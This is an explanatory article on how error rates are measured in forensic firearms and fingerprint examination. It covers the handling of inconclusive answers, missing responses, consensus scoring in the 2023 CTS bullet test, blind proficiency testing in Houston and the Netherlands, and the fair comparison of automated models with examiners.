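Luby and Kadane estimate how far inconclusives depend on the examiners and how far on the items. Suppose that a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners gave all of them and the other six gave none, the cause lies with the examiners. If everyone answered "inconclusive" on one of four items and nowhere else, the cause lies with the item. Real studies fall in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate

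*r* = (variance between examiners) / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

and treat the fraction *r* of the inconclusives as failures. Because examiners in these studies saw different items, they estimate the variances with a model from educational testing. It gives each examiner a tendency to reach conclusions and each item a tendency to allow them. The table shows the results for the 2011 fingerprint study and for the bullets in Monson and colleagues' study. The bullet figures cover only examiners who made at least one elimination from the fine marks that firearms examiners attribute to an individual gun.

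| Comparisons | *r* | Reported error rate | "Failure rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same finger | 7% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fingerprints, different fingers | 20% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 37% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different guns | 87% | 0.8% | 50.7% |

Fingerprint examiners mostly abstained on the same items, while firearms examiners differed widely on whether to abstain at all. Dropping inconclusive answers gives a misleading error rate for the firearms examiners who never concluded that a non-matching pair of bullets came from different guns. Their false positive rate was 0.4% when inconclusives counted as correct and 100% when Luby and Kadane dropped them, because the only conclusions left on non-matching pairs were false identifications.

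Biedermann welcomes the analysis of patterns but doubts the "failure rate", which seems to reintroduce the idea that an inconclusive can be an error. The formula also creates a problem when examiners are compared with a model. When every examiner abstains on an item, it attributes the inconclusives to the item, although they show only that none of these examiners could decide. A model might be able to, and the formula would not penalize the examiners for failing where the model succeeded.

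### Volunteers, dropouts and skipped items

Of the 284 examiners who enrolled in the first Ames study, 66 never returned their answers. The reported false positive rate applies to all 284 only if those 66 would have done about as well as the rest. Five of the 218 who finished made 20 of the 22 false identifications, wrongly matching about 40% of their non-matching sets. If the missing 66 included five more who erred as often and the others made no errors, the false positive rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.5%.

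Statisticians call missing answers *ignorable* if, given what the researchers observed, the chance that an answer is missing doesn't depend on what the answer would have been. An examiner who drops out to take parental leave probably doesn't bias the error rate, but one who skips pairs that look difficult does, because errors are most likely on those pairs.

Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, found signs of the second kind. In the data they could obtain, examiners who made a disproportionate share of the errors also left a disproportionate share of items unanswered. Khan and Carriquiry also questioned how the studies select participants. Monson and colleagues accepted only members of the examiners' association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts in a legal database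 of expert witnesses, and only 38% were both members of the association and public employees. The database leans toward federal cases, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that the study excluded many of the people who testify.

Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, estimated how much missing answers could affect the error rates in the palm-print study that Monson and colleagues cite. In the comparisons used to calculate that study's false positive rate, 44% of the participants gave no answers at all, and the rest left 37% of their items blank. Khan and Carriquiry's models treat each missing answer as an unknown and estimate it together with the error rates. One model assumes that the missing answers are ignorable, and another assumes that they are not.

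Khan and Carriquiry conclude that an error rate reported as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% when inconclusives count as correct, and over 28% when they count as missing. They had no information about the examiners or items that could explain why answers were missing, so these figures depend heavily on the models' assumptions and are not estimates of how often palm-print examiners err. They also say that the models don't solve the problem. Still, with so many answers missing, the data can't rule out an error rate twenty times the reported one.

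The palm-print data also give some support for counting inconclusives as missing. In 61% of the cases where one examiner answered "inconclusive", another examiner reached a conclusion on the same item.

### The case against every firearms study, and the replies

Cuellar and colleagues found 28 black-box studies of firearms examiners and concluded that none can establish the field's validity. With minor exceptions, every study had the same five flaws:

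- The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many guns, examiners and items they needed.
- The guns, ammunition and examiners were not representative of casework.
- The error rates counted inconclusives as correct or ignored them.
- The confidence intervals left out differences between guns.
- The researchers did not adjust for missing answers.

The least obvious flaw is in the confidence intervals. Some guns leave marks that are much easier to match than others, even within one model. The second Ames study used 27 Beretta pistols, and the share of matching cartridge cases that examiners rated "hard" ranged from 0% to 62% depending on the pistol. A thousand comparisons made with a few guns therefore provide less information about guns in general than a thousand comparisons made with a thousand guns.

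Monson and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 0.55% to 1.57% for the rate of false matches of cartridge cases. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that an interval allowing for differences between guns would extend to at least 18%. A rough check gives a similar figure. The 37 guns in the cartridge-case comparisons can form only 18 pairs without reusing a gun, and if there were no errors in 18 independent trials, the two-sided 95% interval for the error rate would extend to 18.5%.

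The 18% depends only on the number of guns, the overall error rate and the design, not on how the errors were spread across guns, so it is better read as a worst case than as a likely value. An interval based on the full data could be much narrower, but nobody had calculated one when Cuellar and colleagues wrote.

Chin, Growns and colleagues (2026) reply in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that a single flaw of this kind doesn't make a study useless, because other research can make up for it. For example, a study with too few guns could still contribute to a pooled estimate. But they agree that the literature as a whole has to avoid these flaws and apparently hasn't. Cuellar and colleagues had already argued that pooling can't remove a flaw that every study shares.

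Biedermann objects to the medical comparison behind the criticism because a blood-testing kit is used under much the same conditions in a validation study as in a clinic, whereas crime-scene marks vary widely and examiners differ from one another. This is a reason to distrust a single error rate for a whole field, as Cuellar and colleagues also do. Biedermann still thinks courts need error-rate data, because without them nobody could tell whether one technique is generally better than another.

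### Comparing a model that abstains with experts who abstain

Cuellar and colleagues suggest entering automated methods as participants in black-box studies, which some researchers have already done. The researchers may let the model abstain, or they may force it to choose while the examiners can answer "inconclusive". In either case, comparing the raw error rates is misleading.

Giving each inconclusive a cost makes the problem easier to see. Let a false identification cost 1 and an inconclusive on a non-matching pair cost *k*, between 0 and 1. The examiners' average cost per non-matching comparison in the first Ames study is then

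(22 + 735*k*) / 2,178

With *k* = 0 this gives the 1.0% rate, and with *k* = 1 it gives the 34.8% rate. Suppose a model had to answer all of these comparisons and wrongly declared a match in 5% of them. Its raw error rate would be five times the examiners', but it would do less harm on average if an inconclusive did more than about 12% as much harm as a false identification. People will disagree about *k*, and a claim that the model outperforms the examiners depends on a value for it, stated or not.

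Scoring the model and the examiners only on the items that the examiners answered still favors the examiners, because it leaves out the items they found hardest.

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how a model's error rate changes with the share of items it answers. The researcher sorts the items by the model's confidence in its answers, lets it answer only the most confident 10%, then 20%, and so on, and records the error rate among the answered items each time. The share answered is the *coverage* and the error rate is the *risk*. A model with useful confidence scores makes fewer errors per answer as coverage falls. The numbers below are for an imaginary model tested on 1,000 items:

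| Coverage | Answered | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 22 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 800 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 60% | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |

Suppose that examiners answered 800 of the same 1,000 items and made 14 errors, an error rate of 1.75%. A researcher who made the model answer every item would find an error rate more than twice the examiners', while a developer who set it to answer only 60% could advertise a rate less than a third of theirs. When both answer 80% of the items, the model's error rate is slightly lower, but with so few errors the difference could easily be due to chance.

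Matching and non-matching items need separate curves. In the first Ames study, examiners reached a conclusion on 99% of matching sets and 66% of non-matching ones, so their overall coverage depends on the proportion of each. The 66% is an average over 96 examiners who reached a conclusion on every non-matching set, 45 who reached one on none of them, and others in between. If those 45 were following a laboratory rule, comparing an AI with them would measure the rule rather than their ability to tell pistols apart. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving all examiners the same instructions about when to abstain, or by asking them for a confidence rating on every item, which gives each examiner a curve too.

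The developer should fix the model's confidence threshold before the test, since choosing the threshold with the best results afterwards would make the model seem better than it is. Items that the software rejects as unreadable also have to count as unanswered. If the researchers delete them, the model has skipped its hardest items, just as an examiner does by leaving them blank.

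## Declared proficiency tests and scoring by consensus

Black-box studies are occasional research projects, but most forensic examiners also take tests regularly as part of their jobs. In a *declared proficiency test*, the examiner knows that the items are a test. Commercial providers usually make the items and so know the true answers, but they may also consider participants' responses when deciding which answers to accept. Scoring can therefore reward agreement instead of accuracy, even when the items' origins are known.

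### What the tests are for

Laboratories use proficiency tests to check that their examiners follow procedure and meet a minimum standard. According to CSAFE, laboratories also need them for accreditation. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, compare the tests to calibration checks, which can reveal an unreliable instrument but can't guarantee accurate readings in the field.

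Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), an American company, is a major provider of proficiency tests. Error rates on its firearms tests are usually 1% or less, partly because the tests are easy. A federal commission wrote that providers usually make such tests "relatively easy for a competent analyst", and CTS's president acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, surveyed 198 fingerprint examiners who had just taken a CTS test. The examiners found it relatively easy, and software rated its prints as high quality.

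An easy test can reveal an examiner who lacks basic competence, but it can't show that a model is better than the experts, because nearly all of them get the top score and the most a model can do is tie with them.

Examiners nevertheless cite their clean test records in court as evidence of their skill, and lawyers and witnesses discuss the overall scores as if they were error rates for the field. CTS states that its tests do not establish such rates. The Texas Forensic Science Commission lists long-standing criticisms of using the scores this way: the tests are easier than casework, examiners may have to change their usual method to fit the provider's format, and people behave differently when they know a wrong answer will count against them.

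Even a long clean record provides little evidence about rare errors. Suppose an examiner takes one test a year for 25 years, each with two non-matching items, and never declares a false match. By the rule of three, the examiner's false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, and that limit applies only to items as easy as those tested.

### The 2023 bullet test

In October 2023, CTS released a harder test, number 23-5262. In its scenario, police had found four bullets at a crime scene and seized a CZ 75 pistol from a suspect. Participants received three bullets test-fired from that pistol and had to decide whether it had also fired each of the four questioned bullets.

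It had fired none of them. Bullets 2, 3 and 5 came from another CZ pistol with the same type of rifling, the spiral grooves inside the barrel. Bullet 4 came from a Desert Eagle, whose rifling has a different shape, so it was meant to be easy to eliminate. The 280 participants gave these answers:

| | Bullet 2 | Bullet 3 | Bullet 5 | Total for 2, 3 and 5 | Bullet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification (wrong)** | 57 | 51 | 53 | 161 | 1 |
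| **Inconclusive** | 135 | 137 | 135 | 407 | 3 |
| **Elimination (right)** | 88 | 92 | 92 | 272 | 275 |

One participant left the answer for bullet 4 blank. On the three difficult bullets, 161 of 840 answers (19.2%) were false identifications, nearly half were inconclusive, and about a third were correct eliminations. Leaving out the inconclusive answers raises the false positive rate to 161 of 433, or 37%. Scurich and Albright report this rate as "as high as 35%", slightly lower than the rate calculated from their own counts.

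The 840 answers were far from independent. Only 61 participants made the 161 errors, an average of 2.6 out of a possible three each, so someone who wrongly matched one bullet usually matched the others too. All three bullets came from one gun, which participants compared with one other gun. Cuellar and colleagues had objected that firearms studies use too few guns, and this test used a single difficult pair. It shows that many examiners can confuse two particular pistols, but not how often they would confuse other pairs.

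### How the consensus became a correct answer

CTS knew that elimination was the true answer for all four bullets, but it also accepted "inconclusive" for bullets 2, 3 and 5. Scurich and Albright attribute this to inconclusive being the most common answer. The decision also had a basis in a trial by three laboratories before the test's release, in which eight of the nine answers on the difficult bullets were inconclusive. CTS also groups the two answers together when guns have the same class characteristics, because some laboratories do not allow eliminations in that situation.

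*Consensus scoring* means judging each participant by the answers of the group. It is an expert-consensus reference standard, but unusually, the provider already knows the truth. In Collaborative Testing Services' *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024), the company's president explained that the company follows an international standard for setting the accepted answer, and that the participants' consensus may differ from the known truth. Other providers also combine consensus with known truth. Forensic Testing Services' *FTS 24 GSR Summary Report* (2024), which covers a gunshot-residue test, lists source information, laboratory checks before distribution and participants' consensus as factors in setting the accepted answer.

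The best argument for consensus scoring is that knowing which gun fired a bullet doesn't settle how much an examiner could reasonably conclude from the bullet. AFTE, the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, defines an identification as agreement greater than different tools can produce, but gives no numerical threshold. The judgment of many examiners can stand in for that threshold, and it helps laboratories notice someone whose answers are far from everyone else's. According to an older text on the website of AFTE (2024), a test made up mostly of bullets from different barrels with the same rifling should produce mostly inconclusive answers.

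The argument against scoring by consensus is that a better examiner loses points for being right when the majority is wrong. AFTE's committee on the 2023 test quoted Arkes and Koehler's example of a skilled examiner who notices subtle signs that two items came from different sources, while most examiners answer "inconclusive". If only the majority's answer is accepted, the skilled examiner's correct elimination counts as an error.

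A model that saw more than the examiners did would lose points in the same way. The table applies three scoring rules to bullets 2, 3 and 5, and CTS used the middle one.

| | Only elimination accepted | Elimination or inconclusive accepted | Only the most common answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 280 participants | 32% | 81% | 48% |
| A model that eliminates all three bullets | 100% | 100% | 0% |
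| A model that answers "inconclusive" to all three | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Under strict consensus scoring, the model that gets every answer right scores zero. CTS's more lenient rule doesn't penalize that model, but it gives the same score to a model that never reaches a conclusion. Neither rule could show that the first model is better than the test's participants.

Scurich and Albright are not persuaded by either objection. They call the first a matter of definition, because anyone who adopts the consensus as the criterion can't also call it wrong. That criterion determines who passes the test, but not whether the bullet came from the suspect's gun, which is what a court wants to know. They call the second moot because, they say, there is no empirical way to tell skilled examiners from unskilled ones. But a test with enough known-origin items of varying difficulty would do that, and they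 also say that a good proficiency test must separate the best performers from the worst.

The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Laboratory Self-Disclosure No. 22.17* (2023) describes a different problem, which arises when a laboratory accepts every inconclusive answer. The police crime laboratory in Fort Worth had a policy of not counting a documented inconclusive as an error, whatever the expected answer was. In one series of firearms tests, three of its four participants answered "inconclusive" when the consensus was elimination, and the laboratory passed all three. The fourth gave the consensus answer, but took the test after the provider had published the results. The commission concluded that the policy, which the laboratory has since changed, gave examiners an incentive to choose "inconclusive" on difficult comparisons.

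### The examiners' association investigates

AFTE set up a committee to find out why so many participants had matched the wrong gun, and published the findings in *Report of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners* (2024). The committee found no evidence that CTS had mixed up the bullets. It heard from four examiners who had made false identifications and received 119 usable survey responses, 15 of them from people who reported at least one false identification.

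The four accounts show how much besides the marks on the bullets went into the answers:

- **Examiner 1** had taken CTS tests since 1998 without a wrong answer and had never answered "inconclusive" on one. This examiner spent nearly 10 hours on the test and felt that a definite answer "should be" possible.
- **Examiner 2** spent 32 hours on the comparisons and planned to answer "inconclusive". Three days before the deadline, the laboratory changed its quality manual, and the examiner took the new wording to mean that only definite answers would pass.
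- **Examiner 3** had about six months of independent casework experience, was running out of time, and believed that a test could have only right or wrong answers.
- **Examiner 4** found the reference bullets poorly marked and would have fired more of them in a real case.

The committee concluded from the accounts and the survey that some examiners relied on assumptions about the test or their laboratory's rules, some spent far longer than usual without taking this as a warning that the evidence was thin, and others treated a lack of disagreement as agreement. When two bullets have only a few marks each, some may line up by chance, and there is little else to contradict the match.

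The survey probably underrepresents the people who made errors. At most 15 of the 61 participants who made a false identification (about 25%) responded, compared with about 47% of the others. Those who responded were, on average, only "somewhat confident" in their false identifications, so a test that recorded confidence would have given a warning that the three-way answers did not.

The committee also advised against using the test to calculate an error rate for the whole field, because the errors were unevenly distributed. Of 195 participants in the United States, 18 (9.2%) made at least one false identification, compared with 43 of 84 elsewhere (51.2%). That is a good reason not to quote 19.2% as the error rate of an American examiner. But those 18 made between one and three errors each, so the American rate on the difficult bullets was between 3% and 9%. The committee cites a rate of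 1.1% from 14 years of earlier tests and calls the 2023 result an outlier even for American laboratories.

The 18 participants from Texas made no false identifications. If each had a 9.2% chance of making one, this would still happen about 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence that Texas examiners are better.

### The reply: faults in the test and the practice

Scurich and Albright accept that examiners made errors, but object that the committee focused on the examiners' failings and paid too little attention to how the test and the profession work. They argue that bullet 4 was too easy to reveal much about skill, and that the committee told laboratories to question inappropriate inconclusive answers without explaining how to recognize one.

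They also take the few wrong or inconclusive answers on bullet 4 as a sign of poor basic training. The evidence for this is thin. The one participant who marked it as an identification wrote in the comments that a second firearm had fired it, so the committee concluded that the participant had probably filled out the form incorrectly. Two of the three who answered "inconclusive" mentioned shallow rifling or unclear borders between the grooves.

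#### Different kits for different examiners

CTS fired hundreds of bullets for the test, so each participant received different ones. The host laboratory's examiners checked a random 10% of each batch but didn't compare the batches. One committee member bought two kits and found that the bullets in one supported definite conclusions, while those in the other did not.

The committee scanned ten kits with an instrument that scores the similarity of two bullets from 0 to 1. The three questioned bullets from the same gun scored between 0.28 and 0.31 against one another in one kit and between 0.49 and 0.62 in another. The reference bullets from the suspect's pistol scored poorly against one another in every kit, often no higher than bullets from different guns. An examiner who can't find repeated marks on bullets from the same pistol has little basis for saying that a questioned bullet came from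 a different pistol, which helps explain the many inconclusive answers.

Every identification of bullets 2, 3 and 5 was wrong whichever kit the examiner had, so the pooled count of answers still describes how the group did across the kits. Scurich and Albright therefore go a little too far when they conclude that pooling makes no sense because the participants did not take the same test. But we can't tell from the count whether a particular examiner did badly because of poor skill or poor bullets. Better copies wouldn't remove all the variation. In a study that Scurich and Albright cite, Law and Morris gave examiners nearly identical plastic casts of cartridge cases, and the answers still varied significantly.

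Kit variation also affects comparisons with a model. If the model works from scans of one good kit while the examiners work from 280 kits of mixed quality, the model has an easier test. To avoid this, the researchers would have to scan each examiner's own kit or give everyone the same scans.

#### Expecting a match

Many firearms tests have included at least one true match, and examiners may come to expect one. Of the 13 survey respondents who wrongly matched bullet 2, eight said they had seen some agreement but used other reasoning to reach their answer. Five of the eight had assumed that the test must contain a match. Scurich and Albright describe an earlier test with many false positives, in which an examiner with more than 30 years' experience admitted assuming that every questioned item matched a known item.

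An expectation like this lowers the threshold for declaring a match without improving the examiner's ability to tell guns apart. Scurich and Albright think the expectation may be even stronger in casework. Some submission forms include the request "match these bullets to this gun", and a national database of ballistic images sends examiners possible links between crimes with an instruction that an examiner must confirm them.

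A model that receives only the scans has no such expectation, so it could make fewer false identifications than examiners who know the case story, even if it were no better at comparing marks. That would be an advantage over current practice, but a laboratory might get much of that benefit by keeping the story from its examiners. To find out whether the model also compares marks better, researchers would have to withhold the story from both.

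### Verification by someone who knows the answer

In *non-blind verification*, a second examiner checks the first one's conclusions knowing what they were, as the FBI's examiners did in the Mayfield case. Examiner 1's non-blind verifier agreed with the false identification without discussion. Examiner 2's verifier was also hesitant about the match, but had read the same change to the quality manual and felt a definite answer was necessary. Gardner and colleagues likewise found that verification did little to reduce errors on the fingerprint test.

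Scurich and Albright know of only one empirical study of verification in firearms casework, a European one by Mattijssen and colleagues. The odds that the second examiner disagreed with the first were five times higher when the second didn't know the first's conclusion. For example, if verifiers who know the first conclusion disagree with it in 2% of cases (odds of 1 to 49), those who don't know it would disagree in about 9% (odds of 5 to 49). The effect was stronger when the first examiner had a higher professional status than the second, which suggests that deference played a part.

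The European study used real cases with unknown answers, so it can't show how many of the extra disagreements caught an error and how many introduced one. Scurich and Albright still want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification. They argue that it is worse than useless when it gives the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently. The study supports the narrower claim that a second examiner who knows the first answer is much less likely to challenge it. Ulery and colleagues assumed independent work when they estimated how many false negatives a second fingerprint examiner would catch, so their estimate doesn't apply to laboratories where the verifier has seen the first answer.

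Verification also makes the test scores harder to interpret. Of the 15 survey respondents who reported a false identification, 11 said that a colleague verifies their proficiency-test answers. Some of the 280 sets of answers therefore came from two people, though CTS reported each as one participant's. A researcher would need to know which participants had help, and whether the colleague had already seen their answers, before treating each set as one expert's work or as an independent vote for a consensus.

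## Blind tests hidden in routine casework

Examiners who know they are taking a test may take extra care, try to guess what the test-maker wants, or avoid definite conclusions. In a *blind proficiency test*, the laboratory disguises an item of known origin as an ordinary case. The examiners usually know that such tests exist but not which cases are tests, so they should treat the item like any other.

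*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law-review article, describes a study in which the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, gave medical laboratories both declared tests and disguised samples. Most of the laboratories got perfect scores on the declared tests, but those same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised samples. They had treated the declared tests specially, for example by assigning them to their most experienced staff or repeating the analysis.

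### How the Houston laboratory disguises a test

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the Houston police but operates independently of them, started blind testing in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. A quality division, which reports to the laboratory's executives and not to the sections it tests, invents each case. Its staff take a name from a website that generates fake ones, choose an address from an online map, and give the case a real police case number. The police number their cases in sequence, so a number that didn't fit the date would stand out.

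Several police officers let the division request tests in their names. The division tells the officer about each request, so that an examiner who calls with a question won't discover that the officer doesn't know about the case. Staff take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets the same kind of barcode as real evidence, and it travels to the laboratory by the usual route. In the firearms section, a case manager who doesn't know which cases are tests opens the package and assigns it to an examiner.

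The firearms section's manager and an assistant make the test bullets and cartridge cases by firing guns that the police plan to destroy, guns that belong to staff, or guns from the laboratory's reference collection. Bullets fired into the usual water tank come out cleaner than bullets that have hit a person or a wall, so the two have also fired into other materials, once into a cow's liver. If a case involves more than one gun, the manager could easily lose track of which gun fired each item, because the examiners decide how to number them. The two therefore mark the items with an ultraviolet pen, whose ink the examiner can't see but the manager can check afterwards.

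The laboratory aims for blind tests to equal about 5% of each section's completed cases, which for firearms means one case a month.

The firearms tests are less independent than the quality division's position implies. The manager who makes the test items also runs the section being tested, sets the expected answers, and reviews the results. A result counts as satisfactory if it is correct, or if it is an inconclusive that the manager considers technically sound. The laboratory's statement that every blind case was satisfactory therefore does not necessarily mean that the examiners gave the correct answer in every case.

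### What the firearms tests found

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the raw counts, which don't depend on the manager's opinion of an inconclusive. Between December 2015 and June 2021, 11 examiners completed 51 blind cases. A typical case had nine items and the largest had 41. The examiners gave these answers:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
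|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same gun** | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| **Different guns** | 0 | 106 | 37 | 143 |

The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but they answered "inconclusive" on 31% of the same-gun pairs and 74% of the different-gun pairs. Neuman and colleagues report an overall inconclusive rate of 40.3%, or 225 of 558 comparisons. That total includes 29 items, including fragments, that the preparers had intended to be unsuitable for comparison. Without them, the rate is 225 of 529, or 42.5%.

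Most of the difficulty was with bullets:

| | Inconclusive, same gun | Inconclusive, different guns |
|---|---|---|
| **Cartridge cases** | 10 of 194 (5%) | 47 of 71 (66%) |
| **Bullets** | 109 of 192 (57%) | 59 of 72 (82%) |

The examiners eliminated only 13 pairs of bullets, and in every pair the bullets differed in class characteristics, such as the number of rifling grooves. They never eliminated a pair on the fine marks alone. The blind tests therefore provide no evidence that these examiners can tell apart bullets from two guns of the same type, though the examiners didn't mistake one for the other in these tests.

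Neuman and colleagues conclude that harder cases, made with two guns of the same class, did not produce more inconclusives. This result is hard to interpret because they put 278 comparisons in the harder group, but only 143 comparisons in the whole study involved different guns. At least 135 of the "harder" comparisons therefore did not, and were presumably same-gun pairs from cases that also contained a second gun.

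#### How low the error rate could be

The examiners made no false identifications in 143 different-gun pairs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, or about 8% if we count only the 37 pairs on which they reached a conclusion.

Both limits are too low because they treat the comparisons as independent. Suppose a case contains five cartridge cases from one gun and five from another. An examiner can compare them in 25 different-gun pairs, but the case still involves one examiner and two guns. If those guns leave very different marks, the examiner will probably get all 25 right, and we will learn little more than we would from one pair. The 143 pairs came from at most 51 cases, and zero errors in 51 independent trials would put the limit at about 6%. Even 6% is too low if, as is likely, some of those cases involved only one gun. The comparisons were also concentrated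 among a few examiners, with three of the 11 serving as primary examiner on 109 of the 143 pairs.

The laboratory also lost the correct answers for 12 other bullet comparisons, all of which the examiners had called inconclusive. Either nobody had marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off. The manager compared them under a microscope and couldn't work out the answers either.

#### Two examiners, one answer

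A second examiner checks every comparison in Houston, so the results measure the laboratory's procedure, not one person's skill. The second examiner normally sees the first one's conclusions, which Scurich and Albright point out makes disagreement less likely. Houston's records are consistent with this. Once a month the section hides the first examiner's conclusions from the second, and by the end of 2018 the two had disagreed in 8 of 40 of these cases. In the blind tests, where the second examiner could usually see the first one's conclusions, Neuman and colleagues found only one documented disagreement since 2018. However, managers choose which cases get the hidden check, so those cases may have been harder.

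In that one disagreement, the first examiner called two distorted bullets inconclusive, and the second identified them as coming from the same gun. They talked it over and settled on "inconclusive". The bullets had come from the same gun, but the manager agreed that they were too distorted to support an identification, so the case counted as satisfactory.

### What the fingerprint tests found

For fingerprint tests, five volunteers at a time give a full set of prints, which the sheriff's office enters under aliases in the regional database it runs. The quality division then makes prints on lift cards or has volunteers handle objects such as tools and sunglasses. It labels the cases as burglaries, car thefts or other nonviolent crimes, because the laboratory searches only the regional database for those. A wider search might turn up a volunteer's real name.

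Gardner, Neuman and Kelley analyzed 376 prints from 144 of these cases in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (2021). Examiners judged 92% of the prints good enough to search and made no false identifications. But according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the person who left the print was in the database.

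Little of this was the examiners' fault. The search program gives them a short list of candidates, and the right person was among the top ten in only 41.7% of searches. When the right person was on the list, the examiners missed the match only twice. These figures imply that they had a true match in front of them roughly 107 times, so their own miss rate was about 2%, far lower than that of the whole process.

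Software that scores the clarity of a print from 0 to 100 predicted much of the variation. CSAFE sorts 373 of the prints into three grades:

| Quality | Prints | Correct | Missed match | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (above 65) | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad (45–65) | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly (below 45) | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

A declared test that gives the examiner two prints to compare would not have revealed the 41%. Even if a perfect comparison model replaced the examiner, it would still miss nearly all of those matches if it relied on the same search program.

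### How often examiners see through the disguise

Hundl and colleagues report that examiners recognized 51 of the first 901 completed tests as tests. The 901 include 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew the laboratory was checking them, so the better figure is 51 of 861, or about 6%. The rate varied a lot between sections of the laboratory.

| Section | Completed tests | Recognized |
|---|---|---|
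| Alcohol and drugs in blood | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 (1%) |
| Developing fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DNA, phones and video | 30 | 0 |

Small slips let examiners recognize the tests. The handwriting on the forms was neater than a police officer's, so the quality staff began to write with their nondominant hand. One examiner recognized a gun from the reference collection, and another thought that a gun "smelled familiar". An analyst who received a crowbar found fingerprints where nobody would normally hold one.

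The laboratory wants to hear about these slips, so its director, Peter Stout, offered staff a bet. Anyone who correctly reports a test gets a $10 coffee-shop gift card, and anyone who reports a real case pays a dollar. The bet is worth taking whenever the chance of being right is better than 1 in 11, so staff who took every worthwhile bet should lose many of them. But Stout handed out about a dozen cards in four years and collected a couple of dollars, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*. Staff recognized more tests than that, perhaps several at a time. They seem to have reported only the cases they were nearly sure were tests. If so, 6% is an underestimate of how often someone suspected a test.

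Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues (2018), in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, had the police submit 21 fake cases to the Netherlands Forensic Institute, using cartridge cases from 40 pistols. They announced the study in a journal beforehand so that they couldn't quietly drop it if the results were bad. To measure suspicion, they had the examiners write down after every case, real or fake, whether they thought it was a test.

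| Examiner's belief | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| It was a test | 3 | 8 |
| It was a real case | 7 | 382 |
| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

Examiners were unsure about half of the real cases and half of the tests. The seven tests they took for real cases all appeared to come from Caribbean islands with ties to the Netherlands, and the examiners had assumed nobody would send a test from there.

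The three tests that they recognized each contained cartridge cases from several pistols of the same type, which is unusual in a real request. But a tester needs pairs from different guns of the same type to measure the false positive rate, and the more of these pairs a case includes, the more it looks like a test.

None of the 53 conclusions in the Dutch study supported the wrong answer, and 22 of them concerned cartridge cases from different pistols. Zero errors in 22 trials is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 13% for such comparisons. The examiners were also making a quick check and reported only what the results "indicate".

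### Whether examiners answer differently when they notice

People tend to behave differently when they know that someone is watching, which psychologists call the *Hawthorne effect*. Examiners sometimes recognized the blind tests, so Houston's data can be used to compare the tests they recognized with the ones they didn't. Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, made that comparison with Stout and others in *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025).

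Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners had worked out that some of their cases were tests, and that examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" on a test they had recognized. This is a relative increase, so if they answered "inconclusive" on about 40% of the tests they didn't recognize, which is close to the overall rate, they did so on about 57% of the tests they recognized.

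If this holds in general, black-box studies probably make examiners look more hesitant than they are in casework, and possibly more accurate too. An examiner who would have wrongly matched a difficult pair in a real case might call it inconclusive in a study, where a false match would be embarrassing and an inconclusive has no penalty. It would also change a comparison with a model that can abstain. To match the examiners' coverage, the model would answer about 60% of the items if the examiners didn't know they were being tested, but about 43% if they knew.

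The evidence is suggestive but weak. The laboratory didn't randomize which tests the examiners would recognize. The three who noticed may be people who often abstain anyway, since rates vary widely in Houston: 50 of one primary examiner's 62 comparisons came out inconclusive, compared with 7 of another's 55. Whatever gave a test away, such as an old gun, may also have affected the marks. Because one case can supply dozens of comparisons, a few recognized cases could account for much of the difference.

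Critics have raised other objections. Max Guyll, who led one of the large cartridge-case studies, told Undark that "a number of issues" prevent firm conclusions, but would not discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that the paper had quoted his testimony without important context. He also said that setting tests within one laboratory beside studies of many was "comparing apples to oranges". He is at least partly right about that comparison. The paper contrasts examiners' reports that they call about 20% of routine cases inconclusive with rates above 50% in studies. But Houston's examiners called 66% of different-gun pairs of cartridge cases inconclusive in blind tests, compared with 34% in the first Ames study, where all the examiners knew they were in a study. The choice of items and the habits of a laboratory can evidently matter more than whether examiners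 know they are being tested.

The cognitive scientist Itiel Dror wrote in a letter to the journal that the Houston data refute the validity of black-box studies as conducted so far. The data can't support a claim that strong, because they concern how often examiners abstained, and the examiners made no false identifications or eliminations on any test, whether or not they recognized it as one.

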